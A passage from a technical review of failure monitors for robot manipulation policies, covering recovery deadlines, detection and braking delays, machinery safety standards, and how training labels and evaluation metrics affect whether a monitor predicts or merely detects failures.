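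The dataset has 254 real trajectories and 5,775 simulated ones. An alarm after t_stop counts as an error, even if the box does fall. For correct alarms, Shangguan and colleagues also report the alarm time divided by t_stop, so a value of 1 means the alarm came at the last possible moment. On real data, one version of their monitor had a precision of 0.944, a recall of 0.985 and an average ratio of 0.932. If t_stop were 0.80 seconds, that ratio would put the alarm at about 0.75 seconds. An alarm this late lets the robot work at full speed for longer, but leaves only about 0.05 seconds for any further delay.

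In a demonstration, the monitor slowed the arm down as the risk rose. A motion that had failed at 0.86 seconds then succeeded in 1.3 seconds, compared with a planned 1.2. If the arm had moved slowly from the start, the motion would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. Slowing down is a different intervention from an emergency stop, so t_stop does not show how late the slowdown can begin.

The three deadlines differ in what they count as a rescue:

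| Deadline | Response tested | Successful rescue | Chance of success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability horizon (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | Continue, or follow a recovery script | Task finished within the original time limit | Cautious estimate of at least τ |
| Irreversibility time (Liu and colleagues) | Several ways of rewriting the action chunk | Task finished | No minimum |
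| t_stop (Shangguan and colleagues) | Emergency stop | Box still on the tray | No minimum; judged by replay |

### What can shift the measured deadline

A stronger helper can rescue an attempt from a later point. *RoboRecover* (2026) restarted several policies from the same saved points. At 127 points created by disturbing the robot's actions, π0 finished the task in 32.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 65.0%. *SimPT* (2026) uses a motion-planning program as the helper. After a failure, the program tries to finish the task from the most advanced stage the robot had reached, and moves back to an earlier stage if it can't. The latest stage from which it succeeds is a rough deadline for that helper, although the method's purpose is to collect training data.

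The time limit can matter as much as the state of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT's median successful rollout on LIBERO-Plus took 97 steps, and the full recovery script takes 30. A robot that has to start the task over after the script would usually exceed the 220-step limit if it began the script after step 93 (220 − 97 − 30), even if every object were still within reach. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance at each restart, the horizon moved later by a median of 30 steps, and 29 of 55 failures changed between recoverable and unrecoverable. They ran this test before correcting an error in some of their branches, so the exact numbers are less certain than their main results. Li and colleagues handle the same problem by reporting recovery at limits of 600, 1,200 and 1,800 steps.

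The choice of τ had a smaller effect. Under "continue", 18 OpenVLA-OFT failures were recoverable at τ = 0.3, 14 at 0.5 and 13 at 0.7.

The chance of recovery can also fall and then rise again. This happened under the scripted recovery in 8 of the 20 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested with 32 branches per checkpoint, but in none under "continue". For example, opening the gripper could ruin the attempt while the object is over the edge of the table, but do no harm a second later. An alarm before the horizon may therefore still come at a bad moment, so it is safer to check the estimated chance of success at the time of the alarm. Binary search is also only reliable if stopping works up to some moment and never afterwards. If stopping switches between working and failing several times, the search may find a switch that is not the last.

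All these measurements depend on restoring the saved state exactly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 checkpoints, and the joint movements matched the originals every time. But a stricter test showed that some branches were receiving the wrong camera noise, and they had to rerun those branches. The policy's own memory needs the same care, so Li and colleagues clear its stored observations and any leftover actions before each restart. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) gives sibling branches the same random disturbances, so that differences in outcome are not due to luck alone.

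No one can restore a half-slipped grip exactly on a real robot. Running the 224 branches for a single failure would also take nearly four hours at one minute per branch, including the reset. Shangguan and colleagues could use physical replays because their motion was short and repeatable. A learned policy reacts to small differences in what it sees, so its replays would diverge. Simulation can also miss some kinds of failure. All 262 failures in the RESCUE data were timeouts, and the setup included no damage to objects or hardware.

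Human judgment is a simpler substitute. For 186 simulated failures without an artificial disturbance, Liu and colleagues had two annotators mark the last moment when recovery seemed possible, without seeing the monitor's scores. By this standard, the monitor's alarms were timely in 70.4% of cases. Annotators could do the same with recordings from a real robot, but they would be guessing whether a rescue would have worked.

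## Gradual drift, sudden failure and the time each leaves

The time left for a rescue depends largely on how quickly the failure develops. Gradual drift builds over many steps, as when a robot stalls, keeps missing its grasp or slowly departs from the task. A sudden failure happens within one or a few steps, as when the robot drops an object or hits something. A monitor that needs several seconds to raise an alarm can still help with gradual drift but will usually be too late for a sudden failure.

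### Speed and harm

It is tempting to think of sudden failures as dangerous and gradual ones as harmless, but speed and harm are separate questions.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | The robot hovers over a mug until time runs out | The robot leaves milk on a hot cooktop until it boils over |
| Sudden failure | A foam block slips from the gripper onto the table | The arm strikes a person |

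The speed of a failure determines how quickly the monitor has to respond, and the harm from missing it determines how many false alarms are worth tolerating, which a later section covers. The monitor has almost no time to respond to the foam block failure, but the robot can simply pick the block up again. With the milk there is plenty of time, but someone could be burned if the monitor misses the failure.

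The milk example comes from a benchmark in *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026), where a robot has limited time to act in each simulated task. The milk warms by 2.4 °C per second. Once it reaches 60 °C, the robot has about 15 seconds to switch off the cooktop or lift the pot before the milk overheats or overflows.

### Classifications in use

Agia and colleagues divide failures into erratic failures and task-progression failures. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. For example, it may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and then hit it. In a task-progression failure, the policy acts consistently but gets no closer to finishing, because it stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place.

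Agia and colleagues use their disagreement score to detect erratic failures, in which the robot can knock things over or endanger people. They use the much slower vision-language model for task-progression failures, which they say do not need immediate intervention. Their results support using both. In a simulated task of closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where failures were mostly erratic, the disagreement score detected 99% of failures, after 14.7 seconds on average, and the vision-language model detected 69%, after 21.0 seconds. In tests that mainly produced task-progression failures, the disagreement score detected only 44%, and the two together detected 93%.

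But this division is based on which signal reveals a failure, and it doesn't determine how fast or harmful the failure is. A policy that steadily drives the gripper into a shelf is acting consistently, so only the slow detector is likely to flag it, yet the collision is over in a moment. Confidently setting a glass down half over the edge of a table also counts as a task-progression failure, and waiting 14 seconds for GPT-4o's reply would be too slow to save the glass. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure. They also describe their method as detecting failures while they happen, not before.

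*FailureSpot* identifies three recurring patterns in simulated failures, all gradual. The robot repeats an ineffective action, such as a grasp that keeps missing, its gripper settles into a nearly fixed pose, or it makes large movements that do not advance the task. The typical pattern varies by policy. π0 often repeats failed grasps, π0-FAST tends to make large, unproductive movements, and OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, tends to freeze.

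Podolinsky and colleagues sort failures into ten categories by what went wrong in the task. The table gives each category's share of failures and its average onset for the same type of policy, NVIDIA's GR00T, in simulation and on a real arm.

| Failure mode | LIBERO-X: share | LIBERO-X: mean onset | Real robot: share | Real robot: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 37.0% | 5.8 s | 1.2% | 2.0 s |
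| Stuck or no progress | 14.1% | 15.5 s | 12.2% | 3.8 s |
| Right object, wrong destination | 12.3% | 14.3 s | 0% | – |
| Object knocked over, pushed away or dropped | 10.8% | 15.1 s | 9.4% | 4.9 s |
| Poor placement or insertion | 9.9% | 21.9 s | 11.4% | 8.3 s |
| Failed grasp | 9.0% | 12.0 s | 56.7% | 4.7 s |
| Container not opened or closed as required | 4.7% | 18.7 s | 7.5% | 3.8 s |
| Button or knob pressed without effect | 1.5% | 26.8 s | 0% | – |
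| Plausible but too slow | 0.2% | 60.0 s | 1.6% | 6.1 s |
| Other | 0.4% | 8.6 s | 0% | – |

These times show when the mistake became apparent, not how long it took to develop. They mostly follow the order of the task, because a robot chooses an object before grasping it and grasps it before putting it down. They also vary widely. On LIBERO-X, the standard deviation for wrong-object mistakes was 7.2 seconds, larger than the mean.

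The categories also don't separate sudden failures from gradual ones. Drops and knocks, which are sudden, share a category with cases where the robot pushes an object away, perhaps slowly. That category made up about a tenth of failures in both of these datasets and 18% on LIBERO-10. None of the three classifications accounts for harm, so a dropped sponge and a dropped knife are classified the same way.

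If a monitor could tell which kind of failure was coming, the robot could choose its response accordingly. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor to predict which of the ten categories a failure belongs to, and merged the rare ones only when measuring its accuracy. On new LIBERO-X tasks, its top prediction at the first alarm was right 20–26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and its top three included the right category 56–60% of the time, compared with 43%. These figures give each category equal weight. On new real-robot tasks, its top prediction was barely better than guessing, at 22% compared with 20%.

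Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the top three predicted categories. This is reasonable for choosing between retrying and calling a person. It is too unreliable for deciding whether to protect someone from a collision, because the top three omitted the correct category in about 40% of cases.

### What changes before each kind of failure

Different failures disturb different signals, so a monitor may be quick to notice one kind and unable to notice another.

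| Kind of failure | Early signal | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Planned movements shrink toward zero | Successive action chunks agree |
| Repeated missed grasps | The same movements recur without progress | Successive action chunks agree |
| Aimless motion | Successive action chunks disagree while movements stay large | The size of any single movement |
| Confident choice of the wrong object or place | The policy's internal features may change; the target does not match the instruction | Size and agreement of the planned actions |
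| Outside disturbance, such as a sudden push | None | Everything until the push |

The first three rows are based on *FailureSpot*, which describes patterns found by inspecting failed rollouts. It does not measure how long before the visible mistake each signal starts to change.

One of its experiments shows that a single score can miss some of these patterns. Its training method starts with a score, computed without human labels, that adds the disagreement between chunks to the size of the planned actions. A robot that repeats the same missed grasp may therefore get a low score. For π0, which often fails in this way, networks trained only on this score did worse than chance on new tasks, ranking a random failing step above a random normal one 31% or 42% of the time, depending on the type of network. For π0-FAST, whose failures more often involve swinging about, the figures were 73% and 76%.

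The type of failure probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. OpenVLA often freezes, which should also produce low scores, yet its figures were 61% and 65%. Labels for individual steps largely solved the problem for π0, raising its figures to 91% and 84%.

When a policy confidently pursues the wrong goal, its actions may look normal while its internal features already differ from those in a successful attempt. In a simulated demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot was supposed to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer but was heading for the right one. The monitor raised an alarm before the robot released the bowl. The system then paused the policy, moved the gripper to the left and resumed the attempt, which succeeded. Early warning is therefore possible for this kind of failure, but a single demonstration doesn't establish a success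 rate.

Some events give no reliable warning. Zhan and colleagues built six "sudden-onset" tasks around such events. In one, a latch releases a ruler after a random delay of 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, and the gripper has about 0.25 seconds to catch it. In others, the robot has 0.78 seconds before a rolling cup falls off the table, 1.05 seconds before a kicked ball enters the goal, and 1.39 seconds before falling dominoes knock over the one it must protect. The average time available across all six tasks is 2.2 seconds. It is 18.1 seconds in the benchmark's cued tasks, such as heating milk, where visible changes give advance warning.

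People controlling the simulated arms in real time scored 98% on the cued tasks and 67% on the sudden-onset ones. Every AI agent scored zero on all the tasks in real time. Even when the benchmark counted only a tenth of the agents' computing time, their best score on the sudden-onset tasks was 14%. The agents' real-time scores are weak evidence about small monitors, because the agents were general-purpose models that took between 12 and 131 seconds per decision in one comparison.

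The benchmark also shows how an event can start and end between two observations. In one test, simulated moles popped up for 2.35 seconds at a time, and the agent needed 0.6 seconds per decision. The system could report any mole that was up to the agent, but four of the six appeared and disappeared between the agent's observations.

A robot's own sudden failures may take longer to develop than these outside events. A drop can begin with a loose grip, and in the restart experiments described earlier, the last recoverable moment typically came well before the drop. But a loose grip can look the same as a firm one on camera, in which case the monitor needs a force or touch sensor to tell them apart.

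### From the first sign to a stopped robot

Detection delay ends when the monitor raises the alarm, but the robot still has to stop. The full delay has five parts:

1. **Wait for the next observation.** A monitor that computes a score once per policy call receives no new information between calls. In the LIBERO-X experiments of Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot executed eight actions per call at 20 actions per second, so a change just after one observation had to wait 400 milliseconds for the next. On their real robot, the wait was at most 120 milliseconds.
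2. **Compute the score.** The policy call took 54 milliseconds, and their small network added 0.12 milliseconds.
3. **Average over several scores.** Some monitors wait for several high scores before they raise an alarm, to avoid reacting to noise. Requiring three in a row adds two policy steps. A later section covers experiments with such windows.
4. **Wait for the current chunk to end.** This adds nothing if the robot can cancel a chunk. If it has to finish the chunk first, the wait can be as long as the chunk.
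5. **Brake.** An arm moving at 1 meter per second that slows by 5 meters per second each second takes 0.2 seconds to stop.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to monitor real robots and decide when to intervene. The model checks the scene every 10 seconds and takes a median of 4.5 seconds to respond, while the policy keeps acting. Once the verdict arrives, the robot can act on it at its next control step, 1/30 of a second later.

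The table adds up the delays for the three cases, assuming that the change comes just after an observation, that the small network needs three high scores in a row and that braking takes 0.2 seconds.

| Part of the delay | Small network, LIBERO-X | Small network, real robot | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for an observation | 0.40 s | 0.12 s | 10 s |
| Policy call and score | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 4.5 s |
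| Two more high scores | 0.80 s | 0.24 s | – |
| Wait for the chunk to end | 0 s | 0 s | 0.03 s |
| Braking | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 1.45 s | 0.61 s | 14.7 s |

These totals are optimistic because they assume that the score crosses the threshold at the first observation after the change. A score may take many steps to rise that far. The disagreement score of Agia and colleagues is a running total that triggers an alarm only after exceeding the total that most successful rollouts reach by the end, so even a large change of plan may not trigger it early in the rollout.

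Making the small network faster would barely shorten the delay, since its 0.12 milliseconds are less than a thousandth of either total. Shortening the gaps between policy calls would help much more, because the delay includes three of them, one while the monitor waits for an observation and two while it waits for further high scores. But each call takes 54 milliseconds, so the policy can run at most about 18 times per second.

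For the vision-language model, the largest part of the delay is the 10 seconds between checks. If failures begin at random times, the average wait for the next check is 5 seconds, and the typical total delay falls to just under 10 seconds.

### A dropped object and a stalled arm

An object that slips out of the gripper 0.75 meters above the floor lands in √(2 × 0.75 / 9.81) = 0.39 seconds, ignoring air resistance. This is slightly less than one 400-millisecond policy step, so an object that slips just after an observation reaches the floor before the next one.

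The average case is not much better. If the drop comes at a random moment within the policy step, the next observation follows after 0.20 seconds on average. Computing the score takes another 0.05 seconds, which leaves about 0.14 seconds before impact, even without averaging. Calling the policy more often would not solve the problem, because stopping the arm can save the object only if the alarm comes while the gripper still holds it.

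If no signal reveals the loose grip, it is better to reduce the damage in advance by carrying the object close to the surface. An object that falls 0.75 meters lands at 3.8 meters per second, while one that falls 5 centimeters lands at 1.0 meter per second, with a fifteenth of the energy.

A stall usually leaves far more time. On LIBERO-X, robots got stuck at 15.5 seconds on average, and rollouts that ran out of time ended at 60 seconds, about 44 seconds later. Even with the vision-language model's delay of 14.7 seconds, the robot or a person would have roughly 30 seconds to finish the task. That may not be enough if much of the task remains, since the point of no return can come well before the time limit.

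Some stalls leave less time. On Podolinsky and colleagues' real robot, stalls began at 3.8 seconds on average, and attempts that were merely too slow ended at about 6 seconds. In such a short task, the vision-language model's output would arrive after the attempt was over. Liu, Cheng and colleagues allow three minutes per attempt, so the same delay takes up only 8% of the time.

A slow monitor can be risky even when a failure is gradual, as with the milk. The robot has about 15.2 seconds to act, and a delay of up to 14.7 seconds could leave it half a second to turn off the cooktop. Half of the replies also take longer than the 4.5-second median. In one rollout by Zhan and colleagues, an agent had 7.1 seconds left and needed 5 seconds per decision. It switched off the heat at once and succeeded, but checking again first would have used up the time.

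### Time limits in safety standards

Safety engineers have long had to fit detection and response into a fixed time. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time between a fault in an electrical or electronic system and a hazardous event that it could cause. Texas Instruments, in guidance for one of its microcontrollers, compares it to the process safety time in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within the interval:

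detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

This resembles the test for a timely alarm in the kitchen-robot experiments described earlier, which also allowed for the time a repair takes. The main difference is that the safety standard uses the shortest possible interval, so a monitor that usually responds in one second but sometimes takes three has to meet the limit at three. The comparison is only an analogy, because a policy that reaches for the wrong cup may have no faulty component.

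Engineers have trouble marking these times too. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the car industry can record precisely when a fault occurs but judges subjectively when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

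ISO 13855, a standard for machinery, converts delay into distance. It sets how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain, must be from a dangerous machine so that the machine stops before a person can reach it. The current version is the third edition, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) dates to November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula:

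S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimeters and must be at least 100. K is the speed at which the person approaches, 2,000 millimeters per second for a reaching arm or 1,600 for walking. T is the overall response time in seconds, including the time the machine takes to stop. D_DS and Z are additional distance allowances. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 millimeters, engineers may use the lower speed instead, but the distance must still be at least 500.

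A safeguard that stops a machine in 0.1 seconds needs at least 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 millimeters of separation, before the other allowances. The same calculation with the delays from the table gives about 1.0 meter for the small network on the real robot, 2.3 meters on LIBERO-X and 23.5 meters for the vision-language model, which is more than an ordinary kitchen or workbench has room for.

Even these distances would be misleading as a safety calculation, because the formula assumes that the safeguard detects the person, and a learned monitor misses some failures altogether. Engineers who measure T must also use the longest of ten measurements, so the vision-language model's median response time would not qualify.

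### Why sudden hazards also need physical limits

For a sudden physical hazard, the robot needs protection that does not depend on a prediction, such as limits on force, speed and separation. A force limit reduces the harm from an unforeseen collision. A separation limit stops or slows the robot when a person comes near, even if the policy's actions look normal. The simulated arms in the tests by Zhan and colleagues have simple limits of this kind. The controller caps the speed of every joint and limits the force of each gripper finger to 10 newtons, regardless of the agent's actions.

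A speed limit also gives a monitor more room to work. Before it stops, an arm moving at speed v travels

v × (delay before braking) + v² / (2 × deceleration).

For the small network on the real robot, the delay before braking is 0.41 seconds. At 1 meter per second, with the same brakes as before, the arm travels 0.41 meters during the delay and 0.10 meters while braking, for a total of 0.51 meters after the first sign of trouble. At 0.25 meters per second, it travels about 0.11 meters in total. Most of the distance at either speed comes from the delay, so stronger brakes would help much less than a lower speed.

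Speed limits slow the robot's work. In the tray experiment described earlier, slowing the arm only when the monitor's score rose added much less time than moving slowly from the start. A learned monitor is useful in this way when there is some warning of a failure, but a fixed speed limit is still needed for failures that come without warning.

Physical limits on force, speed and separation do little about gradual drift. A robot can stay within all of them while it hovers over a mug or leaves milk on the heat. The hovering robot needs a monitor that recognizes a lack of progress. For the milk, a temperature cutoff on the cooktop could prevent it from boiling over even if the monitor missed the error.

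## Training and testing a monitor to predict failure, not just detect it

In most simulated benchmarks, a successful rollout ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed one continues until the time limit. A simple timer can therefore detect nearly every failure by raising an alarm whenever an attempt runs unusually long. But it doesn't predict failures, because the mistake has usually happened long before the alarm.

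### What counts as prediction

A monitor has to meet three conditions before its alarms count as predictions:

1. The score at each step uses only information available at that step. Dividing the step number by the rollout's final length breaks this rule, because nobody knows the final length until the rollout ends.
2. The alarm comes before failure onset.
3. The score reflects more than the elapsed time, the identity of the task or a mistake the robot has already made.

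Some tasks are much harder than others, so a monitor that recognizes a hard task from the instruction can give it a high score at the first step, whatever the robot does. It will then raise an alarm early in every attempt at that task, whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

A failure that has already happened is much easier to recognize than one about to happen. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested MIND, a monitor that tracks human-readable features inside a policy. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With OpenVLA in simulation, about 65% of the frames in failed rollouts showed the failure, and the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. On a real robot, an operator stopped each failing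 rollout about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames showed the failure. The AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, not clearly better than guessing.

The missing footage may not explain the whole drop, because the real robot also ran a different policy on different tasks. The small number of real attempts does not explain the drop, because the median AUROC was still at least 0.86 with equally few OpenVLA attempts.

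### Final outcome or imminent mistake

"Will this attempt fail?" and "Will something go wrong in the next two seconds?" are different questions. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, argue that a claim to judge or forecast an outcome needs a defined event and a stated time horizon. With t_fail for the failure onset and K for the horizon in steps, the two forecasts are:

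- Final outcome: Pr(the rollout fails, given everything up to step t)
- Imminent mistake: Pr(t < t_fail ≤ t + K, given everything up to step t)

Suppose a policy fails in 40% of its attempts at a task. At the first step, the correct probability of eventual failure is 0.40, while the probability of a mistake within the next two seconds might be only 0.02. If the gripper later comes down in the wrong place, both probabilities rise sharply.

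Predicting the final outcome can help someone decide whether to start the task or give it to a better policy, but predicting an imminent mistake is more useful for deciding when to stop the robot.

### Four ways to label the steps of a failed rollout

The training labels determine which of these questions the score answers. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways to label a failed rollout. The table applies them to the invented lid rollout from earlier, in which the lid slips at call 7 of 10. It uses a window that reaches back two calls.

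| Steps labeled as failure | Calls 1–4 | Calls 5–7 | Calls 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | failure | failure | failure |
| Window before onset | normal | failure | left out |
| Window and everything after | normal | failure | failure |
| Every step up to onset | failure | failure | left out |

All four schemes label every step of a successful rollout as normal. The window was about 2.4 seconds long in the experiments. Steps marked "left out" have no effect on training. Podolinsky and colleagues leave out the steps after onset because labeling them normal would teach the network that an attempt with a visible mistake is going well.

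In a failed attempt, SAFE labels every step as failure, while VLA-TuG gives that label to every step up to the onset of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a predictor needs to learn what attempts look like when they are about to fail, and that footage from after a mistake instead teaches a network to recognize attempts that have already failed.

A network trained on such labels learns to output roughly the share of similar-looking steps that were labeled as failure. If the labels mark only a window before onset, this score approximates the chance of an imminent mistake. If they mark every step up to onset, as in VLA-TuG, it approximates the chance that the attempt will eventually fail, given that nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. VLA-TuG is therefore trained to forecast the final outcome, even though its purpose is to raise an alarm before a particular mistake.

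### How much the labels matter

Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with each set of labels. The table shows the network's early detection rate on tasks it had not seen in training, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, the same measure as in their test of shifted onsets.

| Steps labeled as failure | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T |
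|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step up to onset | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| All steps | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 | 52.0 | 43.8 |
| Window before onset | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 | 45.4 | 39.5 |
| Window and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 50.2 | 41.8 |

Random alarms would score about 20 if the time before onset were as long as a successful rollout, because the early detection rate would then equal the false-alarm rate. By that measure, two of the alternatives were at or barely above chance on new skills.

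Averaged over all the LIBERO-X tests, including those on familiar tasks, the alternatives reduced the early-detection area by between 24% (window before onset) and 50% (window and everything after). On LIBERO-10, the average reductions were 1% to 14%. With π0.5, labeling all steps scored slightly higher, but those results varied so much between data splits that the difference means little.

The difference between the two benchmarks may come from how long failed attempts continue after the mistake. On LIBERO-X, the mistake began at about 12 seconds on average and the time limit was 60 seconds, so about 80% of a failed rollout that ran to the limit came after the mistake began. On LIBERO-10, the mistake began at 10 or 11 seconds on average and the limit was about 26 seconds, so the share was about 60%. The more of this late footage the training labels include, the more a network can improve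 its training performance by recognizing that a mistake has already happened or that the attempt has run long.

The score depends on more than the labels. SAFE-LSTM also trains on all steps, but it scored 30.1 on new skills, while VLA-TuG's network scored 21.6 with the same labels. SAFE-LSTM uses a different training loss and a time-varying threshold, so part of the network's lower score may come from combining all-step labels with a constant threshold.

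Training on footage from after onset can also help a monitor identify the type of failure. On new LIBERO-X tasks, the network trained on all steps identified the type correctly at its first alarm 26–30% of the time, compared with 20–26% for the network trained on steps up to onset. The network trained on all steps probably did better because its alarms came later, when the type of failure was easier to see.

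### Does labeling normal steps as failure add noise?

*FailureSpot* argues against labeling every step of a failed rollout as failure, because the robot often behaves normally at first. Nearly identical steps from successful and failed rollouts then get opposite labels. The same objection applies to VLA-TuG's labels, which also mark every early step of a failed rollout as failure.

*FailureSpot* instead labels steps as failure only from the point where the failure begins. On new tasks, it ranked π0's failing steps above normal ones 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the similar network from *SAFE*. But the *SAFE* network was slightly ahead with OpenVLA, at 65% to 63%.

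Precise labels alone were also not enough. With π0, a network trained only on *FailureSpot*'s small set of step labels reached 62%, well below *SAFE*, which could use the outcomes of all the training rollouts. *FailureSpot* needed additional training on action patterns to do better.

Both sets of results can be right because the two evaluations score early alarms differently. *FailureSpot* scores "normal" as the correct answer until the mistake and "failure" as the correct answer afterwards. If a monitor anticipates the slipping lid and gives a high score at call 5, that step counts against it. Podolinsky and colleagues count the same alarm as a success. Their labels covering the window and everything after it are the closest to *FailureSpot*'s, and these did worst at early detection on LIBERO-X.

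Whether the early labels are noise also depends on whether the early steps contain any sign of the failure. When a robot heads for the wrong object, as in many LIBERO-X failures, there may be a sign from the start, which would make the failure label informative. When there is no sign, similar steps appear in training with both labels, and the network learns to give them a score in between.

For example, if 40% of attempts that look a certain way go on to fail, the score for those steps will be about 0.4. If 80% fail once the gripper is badly tilted, the score will then rise to about 0.8. The mixed labels blur the moment of onset, which *FailureSpot* is designed to locate, but the score can still rise when a real warning sign appears.

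MIND avoids the conflict by excluding the steps before onset from training. That suits a monitor meant to detect failures quickly, but it gives the network no examples of an approaching failure.

### Acting on an early forecast

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tests whether a forecast of the final outcome is good enough to act on. A small policy, SmolVLA, controls a simulated robot. When the predicted outcome is bad enough, π0.5, a policy about nine times larger, takes over at the end of the current action chunk and keeps control for at least three chunks.

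A small network predicts failure from SmolVLA's internal activations. Chen trained it on only the first 30% of each rollout, labeled with the final outcome, and kept all steps of a rollout in the same split (training, validation or test). Its AUROC over that early window was 0.764 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.84). In a smaller pilot, the network's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.63 for disagreement between successive action chunks.

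AUROC does not measure whether acting on the forecast helps, so Chen ran 700 attempts with each of several handover rules, using the same tasks and starting states. SmolVLA failed 646 times when it ran alone. In the two control conditions, π0.5 was in charge for about the same share of the time as with forecast-based handovers, but the handovers did not depend on the forecast.

| When π0.5 takes over | Failures recovered, of 646 | Successes disrupted, of 54 |
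|---|---|---|
| When the forecast is bad | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| At similar points in the rollout, ignoring the forecast | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| At random steps | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |

The forecast roughly doubled the number of rescues for the same amount of help, which is good evidence that it contains useful information. Task difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When Chen divided the tasks into three groups by difficulty, the forecast beat random handovers in all three. It also beat the other control in the two easier groups, but the result for the hardest group was unclear.

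The forecast's lead may be smaller than 5 percentage points, because the simulator did not always give the same result on different machines. Of the 700 attempts, 212 had more than one recorded outcome. When Chen repeatedly chose among these outcomes at random, the forecast stayed ahead every time, but its lead was typically about 2.5 points.

This was not the most effective way to rescue attempts either. Using π0.5 throughout recovered 31.9% of the failures. Returning to an earlier point and trying again recovered 15.5%, with a method that Chen describes in the setup as using only SmolVLA.

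AEGIS also has no labels for failure onset. Some of its alarms may have come after a mistake that the robot could still correct, so the experiment is clearer evidence for early intervention than for prediction before onset.

### High AUROC, low precision

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tried to predict failures shortly before they happened. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activations to recognize the steps just before a failure.

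In tests on failed attempts, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.972, meaning that a random step from the last 15 before the failure scored higher than a random step from elsewhere about 97% of the time. But the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as recall increases, was only 0.352. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are in the 15-step window, and recall is the share of steps in the window that the classifier flags.

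The two results are consistent because the window is a small part of a rollout. Suppose a failed attempt lasts 500 steps and 16 of them, counting the failure step itself, belong to the window. A threshold that flags 13 of the 16 and 5% of the other 484 produces 24 wrong flags, so only 13 of 37 flagged steps, or 35%, are correct. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare the window steps are. The lower result is still far better than chance, since a random ranking in this example would have a precision-recall area of about 0.03.

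The 0.972 also may not hold in new attempts. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the classifier on separate runs with the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so they describe the result as separating known cases after the fact, not as predicting new ones. If their software found no wrong object, drop or stall in a failed attempt, it labeled the failure as occurring at the time limit, so a clock could identify the last 15 steps of those attempts perfectly.

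The classifier did much worse when Mahato and Ren tested it, without retraining, on camera images that were shifted around instead of partly covered. Its AUROC on failed attempts fell to 0.689 and its precision-recall area to 0.062. Some of what the classifier had learned therefore carried over, but much of its success was specific to the original conditions. They also changed the image colors, but could not score the classifier on those images because none of the 100 attempts failed, which is surprising given that 43 of 100 failed with unaltered images.

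With unaltered images, the best classifier averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of those attempts may have been failing, so this average is not a false-alarm rate, but it shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still interrupt often. One reason is that Mahato and Ren set the threshold using scores from individual steps rather than the maximum score from each rollout.

### Tests for shortcuts

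A few simple tests can show whether a monitor relies on time, task identity or familiar examples.

The first step in testing prediction is to cut all rollouts at the same timestep, before the quickest success ends, and score the monitor only on what came before. Ahmed and colleagues did this for two simulated tasks on which failed attempts always ran to the time limit, choosing a cutoff at which rollout length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50. MIND then reached 0.72 for pressing a bell but only 0.58 for lifting a pot. Most of the pot failures happened after the cutoff, so a low score on this test can mean that the warning signs had not appeared yet.

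Even if every rollout is cut at the same percentage of its length, a monitor can still separate many failures from successes by step count alone. For example, 30% of a 200-step failure is 60 steps, while 30% of a 100-step success is 30. Chen's early window could have this weakness if it is a percentage of each rollout's actual length.

The monitor should also outperform a rule based only on elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. Such a rule has a false-alarm rate of about 5% and catches every failed attempt that lasts past that threshold, so it scores very well on metrics that ignore detection delay. But its alarms came 49 to 158 steps after failure onset, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. MIND clearly improves on elapsed time alone, but its alarms also came after onset, so by this measure it detects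 failures quickly rather than predicting them.

A monitor that raises alarms before failure onset should be compared with another method at the same false-alarm rate. Liang and colleagues point out a similar problem with testing whether a progress score increases during successful demonstrations, since any score that rises with time will pass.

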